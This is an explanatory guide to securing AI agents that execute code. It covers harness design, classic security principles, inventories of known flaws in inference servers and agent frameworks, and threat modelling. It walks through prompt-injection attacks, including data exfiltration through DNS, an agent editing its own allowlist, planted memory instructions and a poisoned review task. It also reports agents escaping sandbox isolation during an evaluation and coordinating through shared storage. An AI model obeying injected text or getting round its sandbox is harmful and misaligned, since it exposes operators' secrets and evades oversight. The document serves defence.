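# Security engineering for AI systems that execute code

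## What an AI system that runs code is made of

An AI system that executes code joins a language model to ordinary software that runs the model's commands on a computer. The software returns each command's output to the model, which then writes the next command. Programmers use such systems to fix bugs and write tests. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by the Australian Signals Directorate and written by six national cyber security agencies, describes them as increasingly used in critical infrastructure and defence. Securing such a system is mostly the familiar work of securing computers, networks and accounts. The new problem is that the model takes direction from text, much of which may come from strangers.

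An agent is an AI model that works on a task by calling tools repeatedly, reading each result before the next call. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The definition in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) has the same two parts, at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. Usage is not settled, though. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, uses "agent" and "harness" as two names for the same program.

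In a hypothetical but ordinary setup, a company maintains a popular open-source library and gets more bug reports than its staff can read, so it sets up an agent to handle them. The agent receives 200 reports a day, all from a public tracker where anyone may post. For each report, it fetches a copy of the code, installs the packages the code depends on, edits the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request (a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge or reject). The agent holds two secrets: a repository token that lets it read and write the company's code, and a model API key that lets it send requests to the model's vendor at the company's expense.

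### One bug report, step by step

Suppose someone reports that the library crashes on an empty file. The harness first assembles a prompt, the full text that the model will receive. Bolin describes the starting prompt in Codex as a list of items, each with a role that sets how much weight its content should have. System ranks highest, followed by developer, user and assistant. The harness also supplies a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and parameters. The shell tool's parameters include the command, the working directory and a time limit. The harness adds the bug report after all of this, as more text.

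The harness sends the prompt to an inference server, the program that runs the model. The server converts the text into tokens (numbers that stand for pieces of text), the model generates new tokens one at a time, and the server converts them back into text. The server returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is the model's request, in a set format, for the harness to run a command or use a service. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a README file, and the model's first tool call is a shell command that prints the file. The tool call is structured text and has no effect on the user's machine until the harness acts on it.

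The harness then runs the command in the execution environment, which is the machine, container or virtual machine where the agent's commands run. It appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this cycle until the model answers with a message and no tool call. A single turn can take hundreds of tool calls. For the crash report, the agent might list the files, read the parser, install the packages, run the tests, edit one line, run the tests again and open the pull request.

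Codex sends the whole history with every model call and keeps the old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one so that the server can reuse earlier computation. As a result, a sentence that a stranger put into a bug report can still be in the prompt a hundred tool calls later, when the agent is about to write to the repository. Once the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, but this isn't guaranteed to remove the stranger's sentence.

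The restrictions on the agent's commands may also cover less than an operator expects. A sandbox is an execution environment that lets code reach only what the operator has given it. Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user adds through MCP servers (programs that offer tools to a model over a common standard, the Model Context Protocol) run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

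### The layers underneath

The loop itself is fairly simple. It rests on a great deal of other software, much of it older than language models.

In the example, the vendor runs the inference server. A company that hosts its own model must also patch and guard that server. The agent's commands run in a container, a set of processes to which the operating system presents a separate file system and network. A program called the container runtime sets up and starts containers. Below the container is the host kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Ordinary containers on one machine share this kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel that starts fast and runs one workload.

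The agent installs packages from a package registry, a public server where developers publish code for others to use. It then runs what it downloaded, so the system takes in code from strangers as well as text. The token and the API key must be stored where the harness, or the commands it runs, can use them. The machines belong to a cloud account, which is the company's account with a hosting provider, and its permissions may extend to databases and backups unrelated to bug reports. Network traffic that leaves the execution environment is called egress, which includes both ordinary requests to the registry and any copy of the repository token sent to someone else's server.

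A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system with different levels of trust. The bug-fixing agent has one where the public report enters the prompt and another where a tool call passes from the model to the harness. Others are at the kernel, the registry and the cloud account. The agencies' guidance treats every component as adding to the attack surface, the places where an outsider can try to get in.

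### Guards and deputies

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) dealt with a computer shared by many people's programs. It described a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a guarded door. The guard is now called a reference monitor, the component that checks each requested action against a policy and allows or refuses it. For the bug-fixing agent, this could be a gateway that checks every outgoing connection and refuses it by default, with exceptions for the registry, the repository and the model's vendor. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred refusing by default because a mistake in a list of permitted addresses tends to block something useful, which leads someone to complain, while a mistake in a list of forbidden addresses lets something through, perhaps for years.

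The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from companies and universities including Google and NVIDIA, includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor in this set. It excludes the model because an attacker may be able to steer it.

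Least privilege, another of the 1975 principles, comes up often in work on agents. It is the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. The bug-fixing agent has to push a branch and open a pull request in one repository, so giving it a token that can also delete repositories breaks the rule. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to the task of commenting on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. Its next task will need different permissions, which makes the rule harder to apply to an agent than to a phone app with one fixed purpose.

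Complete mediation requires the system to check every request and leave no path around the check. A harness that inspects shell commands but lets other tool calls through unchecked does not meet this rule. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that remember the result of an old check. The agencies' guidance illustrates the risk with a customer-support agent that receives broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, and the agent, still relying on its stored permissions, can call account-management functions that should have required a fresh check each time.

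Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, counted least privilege as a staple of security practice but listed complete mediation among the principles that had "failed to thrive". Neglecting complete mediation is more dangerous with agents, because an agent may try several routes to finish a task and needs only one unchecked route to bypass the controls.

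A system that checks every request can still allow the wrong one. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

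No check had failed. The compiler had authority from both the user and the company, and had no way to indicate which authority it was using for a given request. Hardy also points out that the compiler's code was correct when its authors wrote it and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission, a point that applies directly to agents.

The bug-fixing agent is also a deputy, because it uses the company's token to act on text from the public. Prompt injection is text, placed in material the model reads, that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruitment system that scores CVs, where an applicant hides a line telling the model to approve the CV. An attacker could hide a similar line in a bug report just as easily.

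Hardy's remedy for the compiler was to give it a separate pass for each file, which both identifies the file and authorises writing to it, so that the user's authority never mixes with the company's. A prompt has no such separation. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it predicts the next token from all the text so far and makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness. The practical advice that follows is to assess the impact of a successful injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

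### How the system inherits weaknesses

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, asked the public how to secure agents. Its request separates risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in authentication or memory management, from risks that come from joining a model to software, and it concentrates on the latter. NIST names three kinds:

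- attacks through hostile data, either in training or in use, which include prompt injection;
- models with backdoors that someone put there on purpose;
- models that nobody has tampered with and that do harm anyway, for instance by meeting the letter of a goal in an unwanted way.

An agent can threaten its own sandbox even when no outsider is involved. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which agents in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards used shared infrastructure to get past their isolation. The agents compromised systems at both companies.

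Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that respondents to CAISI widely agreed that agents bring novel threats and that security concerns hold back adoption. Most also thought that the basic principles of cyber security still apply but need adapting. One way to adapt them is to use a control overlay, which is a set of security controls selected from a general catalogue, such as NIST's SP 800-53, and adapted to one kind of system.

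CAISI's division is a sensible way to sort research questions, but it is less useful for defending a running system because one attack can fall on both sides of it. Hostile text can steer the model into issuing a command that triggers an ordinary software bug. The six agencies write that the distinction between AI and non-AI risks "increasingly disappears". A defender may do better to ask how a weakness in ordinary software becomes a weakness of the agent, which happens in three ways.

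The simplest security problem is that the system's own software stack contains ordinary bugs. Many are listed as CVEs, numbered entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Among the worst are remote code execution flaws, which let an outsider run code of their choice on someone else's machine. If an inference server has one, an attacker who can reach the flaw over the network may take over the server, however well the model behaves. As with other software, the remedy is to install the fixed version.

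The system also lets untrusted input reach bugs that it couldn't reach before. Suppose the library's test tools include an old image converter that mishandles malformed files. For years the bug did no harm because only the company's developers ran the converter, on their own files. Now the agent runs it on attachments from the public tracker, which receives 73,000 reports a year. If one in ten thousand is hostile, that makes about seven attacks a year. The company can patch the bug only if somebody knows about it. Otherwise it has to keep attachments from reaching the converter, or run the converter where a break-in gains the attacker little.

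Permissions determine how much damage a security bug can cause. Suppose an attacker gains control of the bug-fixing agent's container. If the agent's token can only propose changes to one repository, the attacker can submit a bad pull request, but a maintainer can reject it. If the token can write to every repository the company owns, the attacker can alter all of the company's products. Patching every security bug would not prevent this, because prompt injection alone might be enough to misuse the token. An attacker who steals the API key can also run up charges, and once the company reaches its spending limit, real bug reports go unanswered.

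The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the same effect in a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments, while the logs show normal activity by a trusted agent. In its reply to CAISI, M3AAWG, an industry group that works against online abuse, reported deployments with "far too much access". It recommended that agents get no access to files unless a task needs it, and then only to specific paths, and that their credentials be short-lived and change automatically.

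## List the components and the weaknesses they bring

A team can't patch a server or narrow a permission it doesn't know about, so securing an agent starts with an inventory. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical agent as a model with memory, retrieval (a search over stored documents), tools and connections to outside systems. A general architecture like this helps a team check that it hasn't missed a whole category, but the team needs product names and version numbers to look up known vulnerabilities in the CVE catalogue.

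A single feature can depend on many products. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, Park's study for the security company Trend Micro, describes what runs behind the chat window of ChatGPT's data-analysis tool. Park found a Docker container managed by Kubernetes (a system for running containers across many machines). Inside were Debian Linux, a FastAPI web server and a Jupyter kernel, which ran the Python code. In June 2024 Park uploaded a spreadsheet containing a link, and the Jupyter kernel hit an error that the web server failed to handle. The case was mild, since the user saw only a generic error message, but the fault lay in two ordinary programs that few people would think of as part of an AI system.

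### What to write down

The most reliable method is to follow one task through the running system and write down every program that handles it, along with every account and secret those programs use. A list drawn up from installation scripts will miss whatever somebody started by hand. For each entry, the team records five facts:

- The version, and which optional features are on. A published flaw usually applies to a range of versions, and often only to one setting.
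- The maintainer. Somebody has to write the fix, and for some popular components nobody answers.
- The privileges, meaning the files, secrets and accounts that the component can use. An attacker who takes over the component can use them too.
- Who can reach it. This includes people who can only send it data indirectly, for instance by attaching an image to a bug report. It is worth testing from another machine, because a program may be listening on more networks than its owner intended.
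- What it connects to. An attacker who gets in will go there next, and sometimes the attack comes from there in the first place.

Two public resources help a team decide which flaws to worry about. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores each flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how hard the attack is, what access it needs and how much damage it does. Scores of 9 and above count as critical. CISA, the US cyber security agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used.

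### GPU tooling

A company that hosts its own model usually runs it in containers on machines with GPUs, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit lets containers use those GPUs. In 2025 it had a flaw, CVE-2025-23266, with a severity score of 9.0. The toolkit failed to secure a hook, a step that runs with high privileges while a container starts, so someone who controlled the container could take over the whole server, including other customers' data and models if the hardware was shared. The security company Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments (The Hacker News, 2025). Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes it. The official catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, records that CISA knew of no exploitation when it assessed the flaw in July 2025.

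In *CVE-2025-23266*, Red Hat rates the flaw Important rather than Critical because an attacker first needs a foothold inside a container. That rating is reasonable for most servers, but much less so for an agent that regularly runs strangers' code in containers with GPU access. Red Hat's own AI product was not affected because its configuration never used the faulty hook, which is a good reason to record settings as well as versions.

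A company that upgraded the toolkit in 2025 had to upgrade again a year later because of CVE-2026-24260, which NVIDIA published on 1 July 2026. The flaw is a race condition that lets an attacker change something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. Saltzer and Schroeder's concern about relying on old checks applies even when the check is only a moment old. The flaw scores 8.5 and affects every toolkit version up to 1.19.0, and version 1.19.1 fixes it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) also lists the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a cluster, as affected up to version 26.3.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offers no workaround that meets Red Hat's standards, so upgrading is the only practical option.

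### Inference servers

Large models run across several machines, so the parts of an inference server have to send each other data. The sender turns the data into bytes, and the receiver rebuilds the data from them, a step called deserialization. Many Python programs use pickle for this, a tool that can run code contained in the data while rebuilding it. This does no harm between two programs on a closed network, but if an outsider can send the data, they can run their own code on the receiving machine, which is called remote code execution.

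In 2024 the security company Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted pickled messages over the network without checking who had sent them. It then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Sarathi-Serve, a research project from Microsoft. The developers had copied code from each other, and the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM".

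To fix the flaw, Meta and Modular replaced pickle with formats that carry only data. NVIDIA made the server check that each message came from a holder of a secret key, and vLLM moved its users to a newer engine without the flaw. Oligo Security sells software that detects this kind of fault, so it has an interest in publicizing it, but the patches from four vendors are strong evidence that the fault was real. Oligo also found thousands of sockets (network connection points) of this type open to the public internet, though only some clearly belonged to production inference servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports two severity scores for the original Llama flaw, 6.3 and 9.3, so whether a team that patches only flaws scored above 9 would have fixed it depends on which score the team used.

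In March 2026, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, described two optional features of SGLang that unpickled network data without authentication. In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) reported three more flaws, with no patch and no reply from the maintainers. In July, CERT/CC listed another six, again without a patch. One of these, CVE-2026-15969, has a score of 9.8 in OSV's *CVE-2026-15969* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database. By then SGLang had a filter that blocked dangerous items in pickled data, but the list of items was incomplete. A company running SGLang when these notices came out had no patch to install. It could close off the server's network access, turn off the optional features or switch to another server, but it could do none of these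 quickly unless it knew where SGLang was running.

Some flaws are in code that the inference server depends on. CVE-2026-22778 in vLLM, which has a severity score of 9.8, combines a leak of memory addresses with a bug in a third-party JPEG2000 decoder. Together they let an attacker take over the server with a malicious image. Action1's *CVE-2026-22778* lists versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0 as affected and 0.14.1 as fixed. The bug-fixing agent's image converter is the same kind of weakness.

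LMDeploy, another inference server, had a flaw of the kind Hardy described. Its image-loading function fetched any web address named in a request, including addresses inside the company's own network that the requester couldn't reach directly. These included the cloud metadata service, where a cloud machine can collect its own credentials. This class of flaw is called server-side request forgery. This instance, CVE-2026-33626, has a severity score of only 7.5 out of 10, but The Hacker News (2026) reported that attackers were using it less than 13 hours after its disclosure. BeyondMachines' *LMDeploy AI Inference Engine Exploited Hours After SSRF Disclosure* recommends installing version 0.12.3 or later, restricting the server's outbound traffic and configuring the metadata service to require a session token.

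### Cluster schedulers

A cluster scheduler spreads jobs over many machines. Ray, an open-source framework that includes one, accepts jobs without a login. Because a job is code, anyone who can reach Ray's job interface can run code on the cluster. The catalogue lists this as CVE-2023-48022, and OffSeq's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw to Build Self-Spreading GPU Cryptomining Botnet* gives its score as 9.8. Ray's maintainers dispute that it is a vulnerability. They built Ray for a "strictly-controlled network environment", where it works as intended.

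Many people run Ray on servers exposed to the public internet. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign that took over exposed clusters to mine cryptocurrency and steal data, then used Ray's own scheduling features to spread from machine to machine. The paper counts more than 230,000 Ray servers on the public internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first attacks. That figure includes servers that weren't attacked and some honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, but honeypots probably don't account for all of the growth.

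The maintainers have a point about the design, but the owner of an exposed cluster has no fixed version to install. The owner has to keep the cluster off public networks and enforce isolation outside it, and can check the configuration with an open-source tool. A company whose inventory recorded only version numbers would see that its Ray cluster was up to date and miss the weakness.

### Agent frameworks and connectors

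Langflow is a tool for building agents as diagrams of connected steps, called flows. Its function for validating code had a flaw, CVE-2025-3248, that let anyone on the network run code without logging in. The flaw was rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and CISA added it to its catalogue in May 2025 (Security Affairs, *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*). The maintainers fixed it by requiring a login.

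The same kind of flaw appeared in 2026 in a second Langflow function, which builds public flows. The function is intentionally open to everyone, but it mistakenly let visitors supply the flow. A flow can contain Python code, which Langflow ran without a sandbox. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-33017*, version 1.9.0 fixes this. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) lists a score of 9.3 and records that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 25 March 2026 and that US federal agencies had until 8 April to deal with it. The first repair fell short of complete mediation because it checked one path to running code and left another unchecked.

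Connectors link an agent to outside tools and can carry attacks back from them. The program mcp-remote lets applications that support only local MCP servers use remote ones. When a user connects, the remote server supplies a web address for the login page. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 passed that address to the operating system to open without checking it properly, so a hostile server could run commands on the user's computer. This flaw is CVE-2025-6514, with a severity score of 9.6. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) demonstrated full control of commands on Windows and more limited control on macOS and Linux. Version 0.1.16 fixes the flaw. JFrog also advises connecting only to trusted servers and only over HTTPS, since someone on the local network can impersonate an honest server if the connection is unencrypted.

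### Which flaws need a model

The flaws described so far are ordinary software faults in products that happen to serve AI, and all of them would remain if a fixed script replaced the language model. Two flaws in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents, are different because the attack goes through the model.

The first, CVE-2026-26030, is in a search function. Microsoft (2026) demonstrated it on a hotel finder, in which the model passes a city name from the user's request to the search function. The framework inserts that name into a line of Python and runs the line. Prompt injection can make the model pass code instead of a city. The developers had anticipated this kind of attack and written a list of forbidden terms, but the list had gaps, and Microsoft's researchers exploited one. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package permits only a short list of safe constructs. The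 flaw affects only agents that use one particular in-memory data store with its default filter.

The second, CVE-2026-25592, let attackers bypass a sandbox that had no bug of its own. Semantic Kernel can run the model's code in an isolated cloud container, and a helper function on the host copies files out. Somebody had mistakenly labelled that helper as a tool for the model to call, and it didn't restrict where files were written. An attacker could therefore use injected text to write a file anywhere on the host that the agent's process could write to, and from there get code to run. Action1's *CVE-2026-25592* gives the vulnerability a score of 10.0. Version 1.71.0 of the .NET package removes the label and adds a check on file paths for developers who call the function themselves.

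The first flaw is close to SQL injection, an old web vulnerability in which a site pastes a visitor's text into a database command. Microsoft makes the same comparison. A reviewer would object at once to a hotel website that ran whatever a visitor typed in the city box, but here the text passed through a model and apparently looked like the program's own. There is a better case for calling the second flaw new. The helper function is harmless when only a developer's code can call it, so the fault lies in giving the model access and hardly at all in what the function does. Microsoft's advice for both flaws is to treat every tool parameter that the model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

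In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a flaw in AutoGen Studio, a tool for building agents. A service that controlled the agent accepted connections from its own machine, on the old assumption that local programs can be trusted. But an agent that browses the web also runs on that machine, so a hostile page could use the agent to reach the service. Microsoft fixed the flaw during development and never shipped the faulty part in a release on PyPI, the main Python package registry. There must be many other local services built on the same assumption, and each becomes reachable in this way when someone installs a browsing agent on the same machine.

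These cases also suggest that any one of four conditions is reason enough to restrict access to a component that has no CVE yet. The component may act on requests without a login, like Ray and the two Langflow functions, unpickle data that arrives over a network, run outside the private network its documentation assumes, or filter with a list of forbidden items. SGLang and Semantic Kernel both relied on such lists, and both lists had gaps, much as Saltzer and Schroeder would have predicted in 1975.

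### The bug-fixing agent's inventory

The company in the example follows one bug report through its system and finds seven components, one more than it expected. The extra one is a web dashboard that an engineer set up to watch the agent's runs and then forgot about. The company also finds that its repository token works on every repository it owns, and that the harness passes the token into the container so that the agent can push its changes.

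The company ranks the entries by scoring each from 1 to 3 for exposure and from 1 to 3 for privilege, then multiplying the two scores. Exposure is 3 if any member of the public can get data into the component, 2 if an attacker needs a foothold first, and 1 if only named administrators can reach it. Privilege is 3 if taking over the component gives the attacker a secret or control of a machine, 2 if it lets them direct the agent's work, and 1 if it gives them little more than they could get by filing a bug report.

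| Component | Version and maintainer | Privileges | Who can reach it | Connects to | Exposure × privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's container, with the test tools | Eight months old; the company, but nobody maintains the image converter | Repository token | Anyone who files a report or publishes a package that the agent installs | Registry, repository | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Harness and its framework | One release behind; open-source project | Both secrets; starts containers | Anyone who files a report, by way of the model's tool calls | Tracker connector, model vendor, container | 3 × 3 = 9 |
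| Container runtime and host kernel | Current; Linux distributor | Full control of the host | Code already running in the container | Everything on the host | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Cloud account | No version; hosting provider | Databases and backups | Administrators, and programs on the host that ask for its credentials | All the company's cloud services | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Inference server | Unknown; model vendor | Reads every prompt and returns every tool call | The vendor's staff and other customers | Harness | 2 × 2 = 4 |
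| Run dashboard | Unknown; one engineer | Reads logs; starts runs with any instructions | Anyone on the office network, with no password | Harness | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Tracker connector | Current; one volunteer | Reads the public tracker, under its own account | Anyone who files a report | Tracker, harness | 3 × 1 = 3 |

The scores are a rough way to order the work, and a 6 isn't twice as dangerous as a 3. The container and the harness tie for first place, but the container probably deserves attention sooner because it runs strangers' code by design and no fixed version of the converter will be released. Every hostile bug report passes through the connector, but it runs under its own account and can read only public data, so the company can accept a maintainer who answers email only at weekends.

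The order of fixes should depend on effort as well as rank. The dashboard scores only 4, but switching it off takes a minute, so the company should do that first. Changing a permission can also move an entry down the list without fixing any bugs. If the harness pushed the finished branch itself, the token would not need to enter the container. An attacker in the container could still tamper with the agent's work, but the container's privilege would fall to 2 and its product to 6.

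The company can then check each product and version in the table against the CVE catalogue and CISA's list, starting from the top. It should read the severity scores with its own setup in mind, since a stranger could exploit a flaw that needs "local access" in the first row. GPU tooling and schedulers aren't in the table because the vendor runs the model. If the company later hosts a model itself to save on API bills, it will have to add them, find out which version of the inference server it is running, and keep that version current.

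## Trace how untrusted text can become a command

The inventory lists the parts of the system and who can reach each one. A threat model adds where an attack could enter, how it could move between those parts and what it could do at each one. In a system that runs code, most of the important routes carry text, because a sentence that a stranger writes in a bug report can become a command that runs in the company's container.

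### Drawing the routes

The team draws the components from the inventory as boxes and adds an arrow for every movement of data between them, in either direction. For the bug-fixing agent, some arrows show a report moving from the tracker through the connector and the harness to the model, and others show command output coming back from the container. The team then marks every arrow that crosses a trust boundary.

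The next job is to list all the text that an outsider can write and the agent might read. It is tempting to stop at the bug report, but the full list for the example is longer:

- the title, text, comments and attachments of a report, and the name of the account that posted it;
- the documentation, source code and install scripts of every package the agent installs;
- error messages and test output, which can repeat text from an attachment;
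- files in the company's own repository that came from outside contributors;
- notes that the agent saved in an earlier run and reads again.

Malicious instructions saved in an AI system's memory can keep working after the initial attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's macOS app that let a hostile document or website plant instructions in the app's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server.

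Finally, the team traces each kind of text to the actions it could cause. The same paper lists four: opening files, running commands, using the network and saving persistent data. For each source of text, the team asks which of these could happen in the worst case, where the model follows the text's instructions exactly. This keeps the team from ruling out a route on the assumption that the model would notice the attack. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which explains how the code-hosting service runs agents, likewise assumes that agents "cannot be trusted by default".

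Arrows that run through shared storage are easy to miss. In December 2025, Cline, an open-source coding tool, added an agent to sort new issues on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and it could run shell commands. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that the agent's permissions only let it read the repository and write to issues. However, its job shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later jobs, with the nightly job that published new releases. An attacker who controlled the agent's job could plant files in the cache for the release job, which held the publishing tokens.

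On 17 February 2026 someone used one of those tokens to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. Cline had tried to cancel the token eight days earlier but deleted the wrong one. The unauthorised version stayed up for about eight hours and installed a legitimate program that users hadn't asked for. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a count of about 4,000 downloads and a claim that the token was stolen through an issue title. That route is likely but unproven. Adnan Khan, who found the flaw and described it in *Clinejection* under the name adnanthekhan, considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but can't confirm that the intruder used it. The route existed whether or not the intruder used it, and a team that checked only the agent's permissions would have missed it. Cline has since removed the agent and stopped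 using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials.

### Four causes of a harmful action

Suppose the company finds that its agent has changed a file in a repository that has nothing to do with the bug. There are four possible causes:

- **Hostile input.** A bug report contained text that led the model to make the change.
- **A compromised component.** A package that the agent installed contained code that used the token directly, and the model never asked for the change.
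- **A model error.** The model confused two repositories with similar names.
- **An aim the operator did not set.** The model was trying to make the tests pass by any means, and the other repository held the test settings.

To repair the problem, the company would have to look for more hostile reports in the first case and replace a package in the second, while in the last two there is no attacker to find. But a token that works on only one repository would have prevented the change in all four cases. This is the main argument for controlling what the agent can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues explicitly that the limits on an agent's actions should hold whether the agent is manipulated, makes an error or has a misaligned objective. A filter on incoming text can help only with manipulation.

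The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident had no outside attacker. It is debatable whether the agents had an aim of their own, since they were pursuing the tasks that the evaluation set, by means that nobody had authorised. They got past their network restrictions through a package-registry service that their separate sandboxes shared. The service could make internet requests on the agents' behalf, and it stored data that every run could read and write, which the agents used to communicate with each other. The sandbox's designers had not blocked either path. If the company in the example ever puts its own package server between the container and the public registry, its threat model should include that server's connections too.

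### Eleven attacks and five principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies which security principles were violated in each of eleven published attacks on agents. Two of its five principles are least privilege and complete mediation. A third, tamper resistance, means that the untrusted parts of a system can't alter the trusted computing base. Secure information flow means that secret data doesn't reach a place that has no right to it, even when the agent has permission to read the data. The "human weak link" principle requires the design to account for people misreading a permission request or setting a policy too loosely.

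The paper's table marks information flow as violated in all eleven attacks, least privilege in six, complete mediation in three, and tamper resistance and the human weak link in two each. These counts are approximate, because the case descriptions name a few violations that the table leaves out. They also depend on which attacks were selected, and a sample of agents that had deleted databases would give different counts. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of one researcher, J. Rehberger, which is also listed among the paper's affiliations. Many of his demonstrations end with stolen data, so it isn't surprising that information flow is violated every time.

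One of the attacks was on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Hidden text in a code file led the agent to read secrets such as API keys and send them out inside a DNS request, which looks up the network address for a site's name. Claude Code asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites. But it mistakenly allowed ping, a command that tests whether another machine is reachable, to run without approval, and ping makes a DNS request first. The agent had more commands than its task needed, and nothing stopped the contents of a secrets file from leaving the machine. Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for lists of permitted items is still sound, but someone has to work out everything each permitted item can do.

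Sourcegraph's coding agent Amp was open to another attack because it could edit its own settings file, which listed the commands it ran without asking. Hostile text could make Amp add a command to that list and then run it. The paper's remedy is to stop the agent from changing such files and to have a person approve any edits. In the bug-fixing example, this means keeping the harness's settings outside the container.

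The paper argues that its principles could have prevented these attacks, but it reasons from descriptions and did not rebuild the systems to check.

### Asking an agent to review hostile code

In AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026), Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf tested what happens when a coding agent checks untrusted code for security problems. They used Claude Code with three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both tools ran on Linux without plugins or special settings, except that each was in an opt-in mode where an AI classifier approves commands it judges safe and stops the rest.

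The researchers added their own program to geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, with documentation that presented the program as a routine security check. They then asked each agent to test the library's security. The agents read the documentation, inspected the program, judged it safe and ran it without asking for approval, which in a real attack would have been remote code execution.

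The AI Now Institute built the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs, Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match the source code supplied with it but ran it anyway. Sonnet 5 sometimes noticed that the added files weren't part of the original library, but it also ran the program. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injection, both said they saw none.

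The researchers write that the attack succeeded "numerous times" but give no success rate, so the test shows that the attack can work but not how often. They did not try to break out of a sandbox. AI Now opposes letting agents that can run code read any untrusted material, and its brief is partly an argument for that policy. But the researchers published harmless files for reproducing the test, and the attack worked on two vendors' products, which makes it hard to dismiss as a bug in one of them. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) notes that there is no patch to wait for and that the danger is limited to agents running in these modes on code the user doesn't control. Anthropic and OpenAI had not responded when ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* was published.

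The bug-fixing agent does something similar whenever it installs a package and reads the package's documentation to find out why a test fails.

### When the model writes the program

Sometimes text becomes a command by design. PandasAI is a library that lets people ask questions about a table of data in ordinary English. A language model turns each question into Python code, which the application runs. PandasAI first passed the code through a filter meant to remove dangerous operations. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the company's security testers got around this filter. It allowed certain trusted libraries, but the model's code could also call functions in other libraries that the trusted ones had loaded. A person who could influence the question could therefore run commands on the machine.

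This flaw, CVE-2024-12366, took a long time to fix. An outside researcher publicly reported a first problem in April 2023, and NVIDIA reported more in June 2024. The maintainers released a fix in July, but in November NVIDIA sent them an attack that still worked. The maintainers eventually added a second language model to check the code, though NVIDIA expects attackers to get past it too, and an optional extension that runs the code in a container. NVIDIA considers this kind of isolation the only reliable boundary. Its article also promotes its own tools, but the nineteen months between the first report and the last working attack support its view.

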